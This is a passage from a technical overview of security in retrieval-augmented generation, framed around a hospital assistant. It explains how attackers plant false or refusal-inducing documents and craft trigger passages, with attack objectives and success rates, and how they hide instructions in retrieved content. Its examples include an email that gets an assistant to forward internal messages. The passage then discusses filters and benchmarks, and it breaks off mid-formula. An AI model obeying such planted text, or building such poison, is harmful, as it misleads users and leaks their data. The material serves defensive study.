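# Prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation, and the control of what enters and leaves the system

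## How a retrieval system answers a question, and where attackers can reach it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that the system retrieves from a document store when the question comes in. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced RAG in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). The team was responding to the fact that language models produce plausible falsehoods and that what they learned in training goes out of date. With RAG, an operator can supply a new fact by adding a document, without retraining the model. Web search engines use RAG, and so do companies and hospitals whose staff want answers from internal files.

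The same arrangement gives attackers new ways in. Anyone who can get a document into the store can influence the answers, and anyone who can ask questions may be able to retrieve documents meant for somebody else. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), who proposed a firewall for such systems in *ControlNet*, argued that researchers had studied particular attacks but left "a significant gap in comprehensive research on controlling inbound/outbound query flows". Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as a query flow, which is hard to judge without knowing how the system works.

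### A hospital with four kinds of staff

Yao and colleagues tested access rights on a hospital assistant, and it makes a convenient running example. One assistant serves doctors, accountants, logistics staff and personnel staff from one knowledge base, the store of documents from which the system retrieves. Each group has its own documents and should get answers only from those. The researchers worked with local hospitals to assemble more than 20,000 samples, about 5,000 for each role. Their example requests look like this:

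| Staff | May ask | May not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | A named patient's medical history | Equipment spending and total revenue on a given day |
| Accountants | Registration-fee revenue for December 2024 | How many pieces of equipment the hospital repaired yesterday |
| Logistics staff | What equipment internal medicine bought yesterday | How many years of experience a named doctor has |
| Personnel staff | The highest monthly salary of a surgical nurse | What symptoms a named patient reported |

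The departments' records overlap more than the table suggests. One sample accounting record has a line for CT scanner maintenance and another for a new scanner at 1,295,753 yuan, although logistics handles repairs and equipment. Wages appear as totals in the accounts and for each person in the personnel files. The subject of a question therefore doesn't reliably show who is allowed to ask it.

### One question through the pipeline

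When an accountant asks a retrieval system for the registration-fee revenue for December 2024, the system has already done much of the work. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) separates an offline phase, in which the system builds its index, from an online phase, in which it answers questions.

Offline, the system first ingests documents, such as ledgers, case notes, repair logs and personnel files, and splits them into passages. Mu and colleagues explain that passage size is a compromise, because a long passage buries its main point and a short one can lose the context that gave it meaning. The assistant in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) uses passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 50 tokens of overlap between neighbours. An embedding model then turns each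 passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores the vectors in an index.

Online, the system embeds the accountant's question too. The retriever, the component that finds relevant passages, then scores every passage T against the question Q. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as the similarity of the two embeddings. With cosine similarity, a common choice, that comes to

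S(Q, T) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

where q and t are the vectors for the question and the passage, q · t is their dot product, and |q| and |t| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, the "top-k".

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question's vector be (3, 4), which has length 5.

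| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Income record, December 2024 | (8, 15) | 0.99 |
| Income record, January 2025 | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Equipment repair log | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Patient's case note | (−4, 3) | 0.00 |

The top score is (3×8 + 4×15) / (5×17) = 84/85, or about 0.99. With k = 2, the retriever returns the two income records. If an attacker adds a passage with the vector (5, 12), it scores 63/65, or about 0.97, and replaces the January record. The attacker has to outscore only the weakest passage in the top k and doesn't need to delete anything.

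The formula's scores also don't depend on who is asking, so a doctor who types the accountant's question gets the same ledger unless the operator has added some other check.

Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower and more exact model that reorders the retriever's candidates and keeps the best. A planted passage must be selected at this step too. The system then assembles the prompt, which is the full text sent to the language model. It contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages and the accountant's question. The language model, or generator, writes an answer from the prompt and what it learned in training, and the system shows it to the accountant.

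*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) marks two trust boundaries along this route. Documents cross the first when they enter the store, where a bad one can remain for months. Retrieved passages cross the second when they are added to the prompt. The model receives these passages and the operator's instructions as one stretch of text, so anything an attacker has placed in the passages can directly affect the output.

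### Someone who supplies content, and someone who asks

In the hospital, the attacker who supplies content might be an equipment vendor whose repair reports go into the store, or an employee with a grudge. If the assistant also indexes public web pages, the attacker could be almost anyone. Zou and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can add a few texts for each question he targets but can neither read the existing store nor query the language model. They consider attackers without the retriever's parameters and also attackers who have them, because some operators use retrievers that anyone can download. Yao and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, a data collector with privileged access who manipulates the corpus directly.

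An attack that works for the outsider should also work for the privileged collector, but a defence tested only against the outsider may fail against someone who can also rewrite the genuine ledger. Nouyep and colleagues ask operators to record who can write to the store: internal staff only, authenticated contributors, or the open internet. In their catalogue of 41 risks, restricting the store to internal sources makes four less likely and eliminates none.

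The attacker who asks questions has an ordinary account, which lets her send questions and see answers but not directly change the documents, the retriever or the model. She can ask as often as the system allows and learn from each reply. Yao and colleagues describe her starting with reconnaissance, in which she coaxes out the system prompt, and then using what she finds to refine her later questions. She may be a legitimate user, like the doctor who asks for the hospital's revenue, who has a valid login and a plausible reason to use the system.

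*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the model's internals and their prior knowledge of the data, so someone who already holds a few leaked records is more dangerous than a stranger with the same login. The paper also notes that an attacker who asks a medical assistant diagnostic questions may be able to infer that a particular patient's record is in the store, even if the system never displays any of that record.

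Security engineers sort the harm by whether it affects integrity, availability or confidentiality. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines these properties for RAG. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. An attack on confidentiality infers or extracts protected documents.

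An attacker who supplies content mainly threatens integrity, for example by planting a false dosage or revenue figure. Planted passages can also threaten availability by causing the model to refuse, and confidentiality by instructing it to disclose other material. An attacker who asks questions mainly threatens confidentiality. Of the 41 risks that Nouyep and colleagues list, 20 concern integrity, 17 confidentiality and one availability, while three concern more than one of these. The availability count probably understates the danger, because the list leaves out attacks that exhaust the model's computing resources and, since it is built from publications, includes only what researchers chose to study.

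The distinction between the two attackers becomes less clear once a system has memory. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MINJA, in which a person who can only ask questions gets malicious records into an agent's long-term memory. This works because the agent saves material from its own conversations and retrieves it later.

### What comes in and what goes out

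A defender therefore has three flows to control: questions coming in, retrieved passages entering the prompt, and answers and other data going out. If the assistant can send email or call other software, the outgoing data includes those messages. If the hospital rents its language model from a cloud provider, the whole prompt, including patient records, leaves the hospital before there is any answer to check. For that reason, Nouyep and colleagues treat cloud hosting as worsening three confidentiality risks. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan processes patient data only inside a closed network, so Enda, Saito and colleagues run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a single server in that network (*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, 2026).

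Yao and colleagues use "inbound query" to mean the user's question, the system prompt and the retrieved passages together, rather than only the words the user typed. Their firewall, ControlNet, sits between the retriever and the language model, where all three are present. Arzanipour and colleagues similarly call the question plus its retrieved documents an "augmented query". "Query-flow control" is therefore a broad term, which covers deciding, by user and by content, which questions and passages may reach the model and which answers may leave. It includes a filter that removes poisoned passages after retrieval, even if the filter's inventors never used the term. The size of the gap that Yao and colleagues saw depends heavily on whether one counts such work.

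The inward flows also run more often than the simple pipeline implies. The Hokkaido system, in service since 14 September 2026, has no vector index. The model searches a tree of hospital documents, opens files, and tries other words when a search finds nothing. Enda and colleagues compared this with fixed retrieval, in which the model received the top ten passages from one keyword search, on 180 questions. Accuracy was 97.2% when the model ran its own searches and 81.3% with fixed retrieval. The gain came from questions that require filtering or counting, where accuracy was 87.8% with the model's own searches and 16.7% with fixed retrieval. The development team wrote the questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other hospitals, but the gain gives builders a clear reason to adopt this design. When the model runs its own searches, one question from a nurse can bring in several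 batches of passages, each chosen in response to the last, and a check that runs once per question will miss most of them.

### How to read the error rates

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, but they define that result differently. Zou and colleagues count the target questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer, while Yao and colleagues, in the hospital test, count the attacks in which a user reaches data outside their role. The same ASR in two experiments may therefore describe quite different amounts of damage.

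Filters make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Many papers report the true-positive rate, or detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Most filters give each item a score and block everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful items through but blocks more harmless ones. A filter's operating point is the threshold used in deployment, together with the error rates that result from it.

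AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a filter's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a fair measure of ranking, but a deployed filter runs at a single threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) compared detectors of prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input) and found that PromptGuard had the best AUROC of the earlier detectors, at 0.874. InjecGuard did better at low false-positive rates, but it still caught only 20.4% of attacks when allowed to block 1% of harmless inputs.

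When attacks are rare, even a filter with a 1% false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the hospital assistant receives 100,000 questions, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter misses 5% of attacks. It catches 95 attacks and blocks 999 honest questions, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the same effect. For one detector that ranked attacks above honest inputs almost perfectly, 89% of alarms were correct when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7% were correct when one in a thousand was. This is why *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes detection rates at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside AUROC.

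Even those figures can overstate how well detectors perform. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) set the 1% threshold on the same harmless data it then used for scoring, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. A hospital has to set its threshold on past questions and then apply it to new ones.

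## Judging the risk from planted false documents

The vendor who files repair reports with the hospital can make the hospital's assistant tell logistics staff that a rival's scanner is out of service by putting that lie in just one report. This is called knowledge poisoning, which means adding or editing documents so that the system gives wrong or biased answers, or none at all.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) recounts that by 2023 researchers could write a few adversarial passages that a retriever would return for many different questions. Those passages were strings of random characters, so they did not steer the model toward any particular answer. PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, made the model give an answer the attacker had chosen. Many later attacks borrow its design, and their inventors usually use it as the baseline.

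### Two conditions for a planted text

The attacker starts by choosing M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each. He may add N texts per question. If D is the clean knowledge base and Γ is the set of all his texts, his aim is to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here D ∪ Γ is the store with the attacker's texts added, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 when it doesn't. The expression is the attack success rate (ASR) over the chosen questions.

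The attacker can't directly solve the problem of choosing text that will produce the false answer, because he can't see the document store or the model. Zou and colleagues replace this problem with two conditions that he can try to meet without that access. The retrieval condition requires the planted text to rank among the top k results for its question. The generation condition requires a model that reads only this text to give the false answer.

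The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a fluent lie about the scanner might lead the model to a false answer but rank below the genuine repair reports. The researchers therefore build each text from two parts, one for each condition.

For the persuasive part, the researchers have a language model write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. They then give a model that passage alone and check that it repeats the answer. If it doesn't, they try again, up to 50 times, although on average they needed fewer than three attempts. For the retrieval part, an attacker in the "black-box" version knows nothing about the retriever and uses the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can swap words to raise the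 similarity score.

Zou and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with a store of Wikipedia passages. Texts that contained only the question filled the top five search results and succeeded 3% of the time. Texts with only the persuasive part took about half of those places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts with both parts succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the persuasive part alone succeeded every time because the retriever returned it anyway, so a plausible false text on the right subject is sometimes enough for an attack.

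The generation condition isn't strictly necessary either. *Prevented is Not Protected* includes a test with a planted passage that works only when the language model combines it with legitimate evidence. For instance, a planted notice might state that every scanner of a certain model is out of service, while the hospital's genuine inventory shows that the scanner in room 4 is that model. A defender who checks whether each passage alone supports a wrong answer could easily miss the attack.

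### What the 97% measures

The headline result comes from 100 questions, with five planted texts for each and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. The black-box attack succeeded on 97% of them for Natural Questions, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches. The Natural Questions store held 2,681,468 clean texts, so the share that the attacker had to plant for one question was

5 / 2,681,468 ≈ 0.0000019

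or about 0.0002%, one text in 536,000. In a further test with 21,015,324 passages from English Wikipedia, five texts were fewer than one in four million, and the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions.

These fractions compare the planted passages with the whole store, but the model receives only the passages retrieved. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's, or 4.8 out of five, so the model had hardly any genuine evidence against the false claim. A bigger store gives little protection when the retriever discards nearly all of it.

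Retrieving more passages helps. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 50, planted texts made up only about a tenth of what the model read, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still a high rate for such a small share of the text, and the operator pays for a much longer prompt on every question.

The scoring somewhat favors the attacker. A reply counts as a success if the false answer appears anywhere in it, which could include a reply that mentions the false answer and rejects it. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, though for PaLM 2 it rose by a point. All the questions had short factual answers, so the results apply well to a wrong dosage or revenue figure but hardly at all to a slanted summary of a patient's history.

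Routine accuracy tests probably wouldn't reveal the attack unless they happened to include a target question. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they hadn't targeted, and the black-box texts changed none of the answers, while the white-box texts changed 0.4%.

### One document instead of five

Five texts on one narrow question may look suspicious, and some attackers will be able to plant only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works largely because its planted texts outnumber the correct ones. Most of the 50 questions they examined from Natural Questions had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so five planted texts easily form a majority. With one planted text per question, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 52–69% of questions, depending on which of four GPT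 models wrote the answer.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached a success rate of 85–97% with one planted text. The text names the true answer, calls it outdated, and presents the false answer as the current one. This exploits the model's tendency to trust recent information. Genuine passages then help the attacker, because they look like the outdated material described in the planted text. One variant uses a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose. The attacker must know both the question and the correct answer, but he can often get the answer by asking the system first.

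AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), targets harder questions, whose answers depend on several linked facts. A lone false document is at a disadvantage on these questions because the model tends to favour answers that several passages agree on and answers that fit what it learned in training. The attacker first has a language model extract from the question the information sought, the people or things named, and how they relate. The attacker then writes a document that covers the whole chain, so that it answers the question completely while each genuine passage answers only part of it, and adds an endorsement attributed to a suitable institution and a recent date. Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions.

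The newest of these attacks is *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attacker writes a document that presents the old answer as formerly correct, describes invented events that supposedly changed it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. Its success rate was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO, matching or beating every rival in every comparison.

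Those figures need a large discount. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115–127 clean passages instead of the full store and added 100 planted ones, so almost half of the index was poison. On HotpotQA it was a third. On MS-MARCO, the index held 9,139 clean passages and about 1% of the total was planted. ToxicRAG's success rate was lowest there, and its lead over the best rival shrank to between zero and four percentage points. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the competing attacks didn't necessarily face the same questions. In a separate test, the researchers enlarged the HotpotQA index to as many as 100,000 clean documents, and ToxicRAG's success rate varied less with index size than that of CorruptRAG's template version. ToxicRAG may well be the better attack, but its 91% isn't comparable with PoisonedRAG's 97%.

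All three attacks present the false claim as better information than what the store already holds, and CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG explicitly call it an update. Genuine corrections can look the same to someone screening documents. A hospital corrects its records constantly, and a real notice that a dosage has changed also names an old answer, a new one and an authority. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that the text of several attacks has the form of a legitimate restatement and that nothing in its construction marks it as false. A screener would have to know whether the correction is true, or at least who sent it.

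### Trigger words

Each attack described so far targets a question known in advance. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) targets every question that contains a chosen trigger word or phrase, such as the name of a person or company. The attacker plants a single passage, which the system retrieves only when a question contains the trigger. In the hospital, the trigger could be the name of a drug, and the attacker wouldn't need to guess what a doctor would ask about it.

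The attacker needs a passage p that scores high when the trigger is present and low when it is absent. He collects n ordinary questions qⱼ without the trigger, makes a copy of each with the trigger added, and searches for the text that minimises

L = (1/n) × Σⱼ [ S(qⱼ, p) − S(qⱼ + trigger, p) ]

where S is the retriever's similarity score. The first term falls as the passage becomes less similar to ordinary questions, and the second makes L fall further as the passage becomes more similar to questions with the trigger. The search changes one token at a time, using the retriever's parameters to pick the most promising replacement. A simpler idea, repeating the trigger many times, failed completely, because the retriever never put such a passage in the top k.

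A second search then finds text that pushes the generator to refuse to answer, give a hostile opinion, or follow a hidden command to disclose other passages. This search uses the generator's parameters, which an outsider won't have for a commercial model. But Chaudhari and colleagues found that passages built with open models also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also successfully attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers from a user's own files, without knowing how it worked inside.

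The danger depends surprisingly heavily on how the retriever measures similarity. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) re-ran Phantom as a refusal attack on Natural Questions. It never succeeded when the retriever used cosine similarity, but it succeeded 97% of the time with the plain dot product. The same change raised the success rate of BadRAG, a similar attack with a slightly different loss function, from 35% to 81%.

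The likely reason is that cosine similarity divides by the length of the passage's vector and the dot product doesn't. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the question's vector is (3, 4) and the December income record's is (8, 15), which gives a dot product of 84. The repair log's vector is (1, 0), which gives 3. If an attacker can find wording that stretches the repair log's vector to (40, 0), its dot product rises to 120, above the correct record's, while its cosine score stays at 0.60. An attacker can therefore raise a passage's dot product through the vector's length as well as its direction, so an operator who isn't sure which measure the retriever uses should check.

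### Refusal in place of a false answer

A jamming attack tries to stop the assistant from answering. Like a PoisonedRAG text, the planted text has one part for retrieval and another for the generator, but the second part makes the model reply that it doesn't know. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested three ways to write that part. The crudest, an instruction to refuse, succeeded on 85% of Natural Questions targets. The second uses a separate language model to write a passage that leads a reader to refuse, and it succeeded on 87%. The third repeatedly revises the passage, comparing the system's replies with the desired refusal each time, and it did worst, at 59%.

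A refusal is less harmful than a false dosage in one respect, since the doctor knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere. But an attack that causes refusals may last longer, because it looks like normal behaviour. RAG prompts commonly include an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model can't find an answer, so staff who see this reply will often assume that the store lacks the document.

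### Opinions, retrievers and memories

FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG are broader attacks, designed to shift the stance of answers across a whole topic. The attacker's documents bias the selection of evidence that the model summarises, without having to establish any single false fact. Zhang, Xin and colleagues left both attacks out of their comparison because performance depends so much on the topic. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves out a type of harm that is difficult to count. If an assistant's answers became steadily more favourable to one supplier's equipment, no individual answer would be wrong, and an ASR based on matching a target answer would be zero.

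Other attackers tamper with the retriever itself. TrojanRAG, described by Xu and colleagues, ties trigger phrases to a compromised retriever and poisoned passages, so that a query containing the trigger retrieves the attacker's material. Zhang, Xin and colleagues consider this threat often unrealistic, since the attacker must alter a model that may come from a large and trusted company. They are probably right about those retrievers, but their objection does not cover an operator who downloads a specialised medical retriever from an unknown publisher. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* treats the supply chain as a separate route of attack. Cleaning the documents would leave the altered retriever in place.

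Agents plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and attackers can also target their memory of earlier tasks. In AgentPoison, the attacker plants malicious cases in this memory and finds a trigger string that makes the agent retrieve them. The retrieved cases can, for example, make the agent use a particular tool. Zhang, Xin and colleagues adapted the method to question answering and made the system refuse to answer 99% of the targeted questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

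That near-perfect rate depends on unusual conditions. The attacker knows the contents of the store and has the retriever's parameters. The trigger is whatever string the attacker's search finds effective, so an honest user is unlikely to type it. When the system reworded questions before retrieval, the success rate fell to 48%. MINJA seems more worrying for a hospital because it needs only ordinary questions, so any user could attempt it.

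### Who can write to the knowledge base

All these results assume that the attacker's document gets into the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues suggest three routes: editing Wikipedia, publishing false news or a malicious website that the system will collect, and having an insider add the text. For Wikipedia, they cite an earlier study of training-data poisoning, which conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of pages. In their own Wikipedia test, they added texts directly to a stored copy from December 2018, so volunteer editors had no chance to remove them. The test measures what happens once a false text is in the indexed copy, but provides little evidence of how often one would get there.

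Chaudhari and colleagues warn about an assistant that indexes all the files on a user's computer. An attacker can plant a document by sending a spam email or tricking the user into downloading a file, without controlling the computer or knowing what other documents it holds. This seems the easiest route, because people receive documents from strangers every day and rarely consider that their assistant will be able to read the ones they save.

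Fewer people could plant a false document in a hospital's closed store: staff, vendors, and perhaps patients who fill in forms. Attacks that need only one document matter most here, because an operator might notice a vendor who submits five strange reports on one scanner, but vendors normally submit a single report. The store's subject may also matter. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats it as the main security variable, arguing that earlier comparisons used several datasets without measuring how much harder detection becomes in some domains than in others.

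### How much the attacker must know about the question

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, AuthChain, ToxicRAG and the jamming attacks all start from a known question. The attacker has to predict what people will ask about, but not their exact wording, because the attacks tolerate a good deal of rewording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each target question five times, and the black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of paraphrases for Natural Questions, 93% for HotpotQA and 79% for MS-MARCO. In a similar test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the success rate of CorruptRAG's template version fell only from 97% to 91%. Recurring questions are easy to predict, such as accountants' monthly request for the previous month's registration-fee revenue.

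Conversation is a better obstacle to these attacks. In a chat, a doctor might ask about a patient, then about a drug, then "and the dose?" Many systems use the earlier turns to rewrite such a question before they retrieve anything, which changes what the retriever looks for. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that existing attacks worked less well in this setting. They also found that a system strongly resisted attacks when it let the model answer from memory if confident and retrieved documents only if it wasn't. That design is of little use for a hospital's private records, which the model can't have memorised.

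Some attackers prepare for a range of future questions instead of predicting them one by one. Xu and colleagues describe three such attacks in their survey. GASLITE uses the retriever's parameters to make a text rank high for unseen questions about a concept. UniC-RAG groups many likely questions and writes a small set of texts to cover them. MIRAGE invents users with different backgrounds and generates questions they might ask. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 cover attacks on unknown future questions or on records that the attacker discovers along the way, although that count includes attacks that extract private data.

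### When the store holds more correct documents

The best check on all these claims is the RAG Security Bench, in which Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran 13 attacks and 7 defences under common conditions. They used five existing question sets, the top five passages by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. They then made two expanded versions of each set by adding correct documents, five for each target question in the medium version and thirty in the large one. Success on Natural Questions changed as follows:

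| Attack | Original store | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Jamming, passage written by a model | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| AgentPoison, adapted | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 1% | 1% |

The added documents helped partly by taking up places in the top five. PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved passages fell from 96% to 48% in the medium version and 19% in the large one. The added documents also gave the model other text to base its answer on. Even when 48% of the passages were poison, PoisonedRAG succeeded only 11% of the time. CorruptRAG's prose version made up a smaller share of the passages, 40%, but succeeded 50% of the time. This suggests that a false document is much more effective against competing documents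 when it discredits the true answer in advance.

The experiment's conditions strongly favored the defender, so its result doesn't show that an operator should simply add more good documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra texts specifically to support the right answers, and the researchers put the target question at the front of each one, as black-box PoisonedRAG does to get its own texts retrieved. A real operator doesn't know which questions an attacker has chosen, and genuine documents don't begin with the questions they answer. The sharp fall is best treated as an upper limit on what redundancy can achieve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried adding correct knowledge, in their one-document setting. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while the rate for CorruptRAG's template version fell only from 97% to 80%.

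The two teams overlap, and Baolei Zhang is first author of both papers, so some of the people who built the benchmark also developed the attack that held up best on it. The benchmark didn't test CorruptRAG's main selling point, which is that it needs only one planted text per question. With one planted text and five retrieved passages, the reported retrieval score, which combines precision and recall, can't exceed 0.33. CorruptRAG scored 0.86 and 0.95 on the original store, so the researchers must have planted several texts per question.

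Still, the direction of the result is believable, and operators can use it to rank questions by risk. The standard dose of a common drug may appear in a formulary, a clinical guideline and hundreds of case notes, and a planted document has to compete with all of them. A question about December revenue is more exposed because the figure may appear in only one ledger, and such questions are common in a private knowledge base. Most targets in the original Natural Questions store also had only one correct passage in the top five.

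The benchmark's 62% success rate for PoisonedRAG is also well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, even though the benchmark used their original code. Much of the gap comes from the model used to write the false texts, GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a persuasive one within the allowed attempts. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, success rose to 84% against the same generator. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini by default mainly because one attack on one dataset cost about $10, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1. That saving makes sense across 15 datasets, but an attacker with a single target is unlikely to make the same choice.

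The risk also depends on the generator. All ten models tested were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much less vulnerable than the others. All ten are now old. Newer models may be better at rejecting planted passages, and they are certainly better at writing them, so an attacker today could do better or worse than these figures suggest.

Most of the seven defences barely affected black-box PoisonedRAG on the original store. Rewording the question left its success rate at 62%. Filters that look for unnatural text or unusually long vectors left it at 60% and 61%. Two methods that make the model explain its use of the passages, or combine them with its own knowledge, brought it down to 57% and 58%. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the results, cut it to 31%.

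Only TrustRAG came close to stopping the attack, which still succeeded 5% of the time. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes suspicious groups, and asks the model to answer from what remains together with its own knowledge. Under attack, the system with TrustRAG answered 68% of the target questions correctly, compared with 82% with no attack and no defence. In the researchers' logs, TrustRAG often discarded all five passages even when all of them were genuine, which accounts for part of the loss. The model could then fall back on its own knowledge, which works tolerably well for questions about Wikipedia but not for questions about the hospital's ledger, which that knowledge doesn't cover.

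## Judging the risk from instructions hidden in documents

The hospital's vendor could also put an instruction to the assistant in his repair report, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling it to add a link to his website whenever anyone asks about scanners. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions to the model in content that the system will retrieve. The user doesn't type these instructions and usually never sees them.

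Anthropic gives a typical example in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells an assistant to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

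### Why a model obeys a passage

The operator can separate the parts of the prompt with headings or markers, but the model still processes the whole prompt as one stretch of text. The markers are usually text too, so an attacker who guesses them can write them into a document.

Developers also train models to follow instructions, which makes them useful but makes this attack easier. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted a command in documents and tested whether 11 open models followed it. Instruction-trained models generally did so more often than models without that training, and larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

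Hospital documents are full of legitimate instructions, so deleting every instruction from them wouldn't work. A dosing protocol, for example, includes an instruction for the nurse to check a patient's kidney function first. The assistant should pass that on, but it shouldn't take orders from the protocol itself. Whether a sentence is information or a command depends on who wrote it and for whom, and often neither is clear from the words alone.

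### False facts and false orders

Instructions hidden in a document change the model's task, whereas a poisoned document gives the model wrong information for a task it still carries out. The harm from injection can therefore extend to anything the system is able to do, such as sending email or running code, while the harm from poisoning mostly stays within the answer. An attacker who uses injection also doesn't need to know the right answer to any question or invent a convincing wrong one.

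*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed the difference on Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's shared files. The attacker is an employee who can save a document to the shared drive but has no access to the victim's other files. In the paper's fictional company, a saleswoman named Eve plants a false report that sales in one region have collapsed, contradicting her manager's genuine report. When the planted report contained only false figures, the attack failed. Copilot presented both reports and linked to each, so the sales director could see that one had to be wrong.

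Eve then added text claiming that her report took precedence over other documents, and Copilot left the genuine report out of its answer. Another added instruction stopped Copilot from citing its sources, which made the answer hard to check. The researchers also found that a malicious document could still affect answers after deletion, so an operator who removes one should test that it no longer does.

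Poisoning and injection overlap. CorruptRAG's planted text makes a false claim about the world, that the true answer is outdated, while Eve's addition is closer to an order because it tells the assistant which document to use. In both cases the genuine evidence loses its effect. HijackRAG, an attack from 2024, combines the two more openly by making the model switch tasks, as in injection, so that the user gets a wrong answer, as in poisoning. Its passages have to rank high for a target question, as PoisonedRAG's do, but they then turn the model away from that question and toward an answer the attacker has chosen.

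This overlap matters when an operator chooses controls, because fact-checking would not catch a command hidden in a truthful repair report, and a filter that looks for commands would let through false statements that are well written.

### Getting the passage retrieved

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues drew attention to indirect injection as a practical threat to applications built on language models. Later benchmarks include BIPIA, in which Jingwei Yi and colleagues test whether models obey instructions inserted into outside material such as emails and web pages. Most such tests put the malicious text directly into the model's input. This suits an assistant that summarises one email, but in RAG the malicious passage reaches the model only if the retriever ranks it in the top k.

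Chang and colleagues measured how hard that is on 11 document collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks. The collections held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added a single malicious text, a command to answer "Yes" to any question, and checked whether the retriever returned it among the top five. On its own, the command never reached the top five in any collection, which is unsurprising, since it has nothing to do with topics such as opening a bank account.

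The researchers then put a short prefix x in front of the command D and searched for the prefix that maximises

f(x) = S(Q, x ∥ D)

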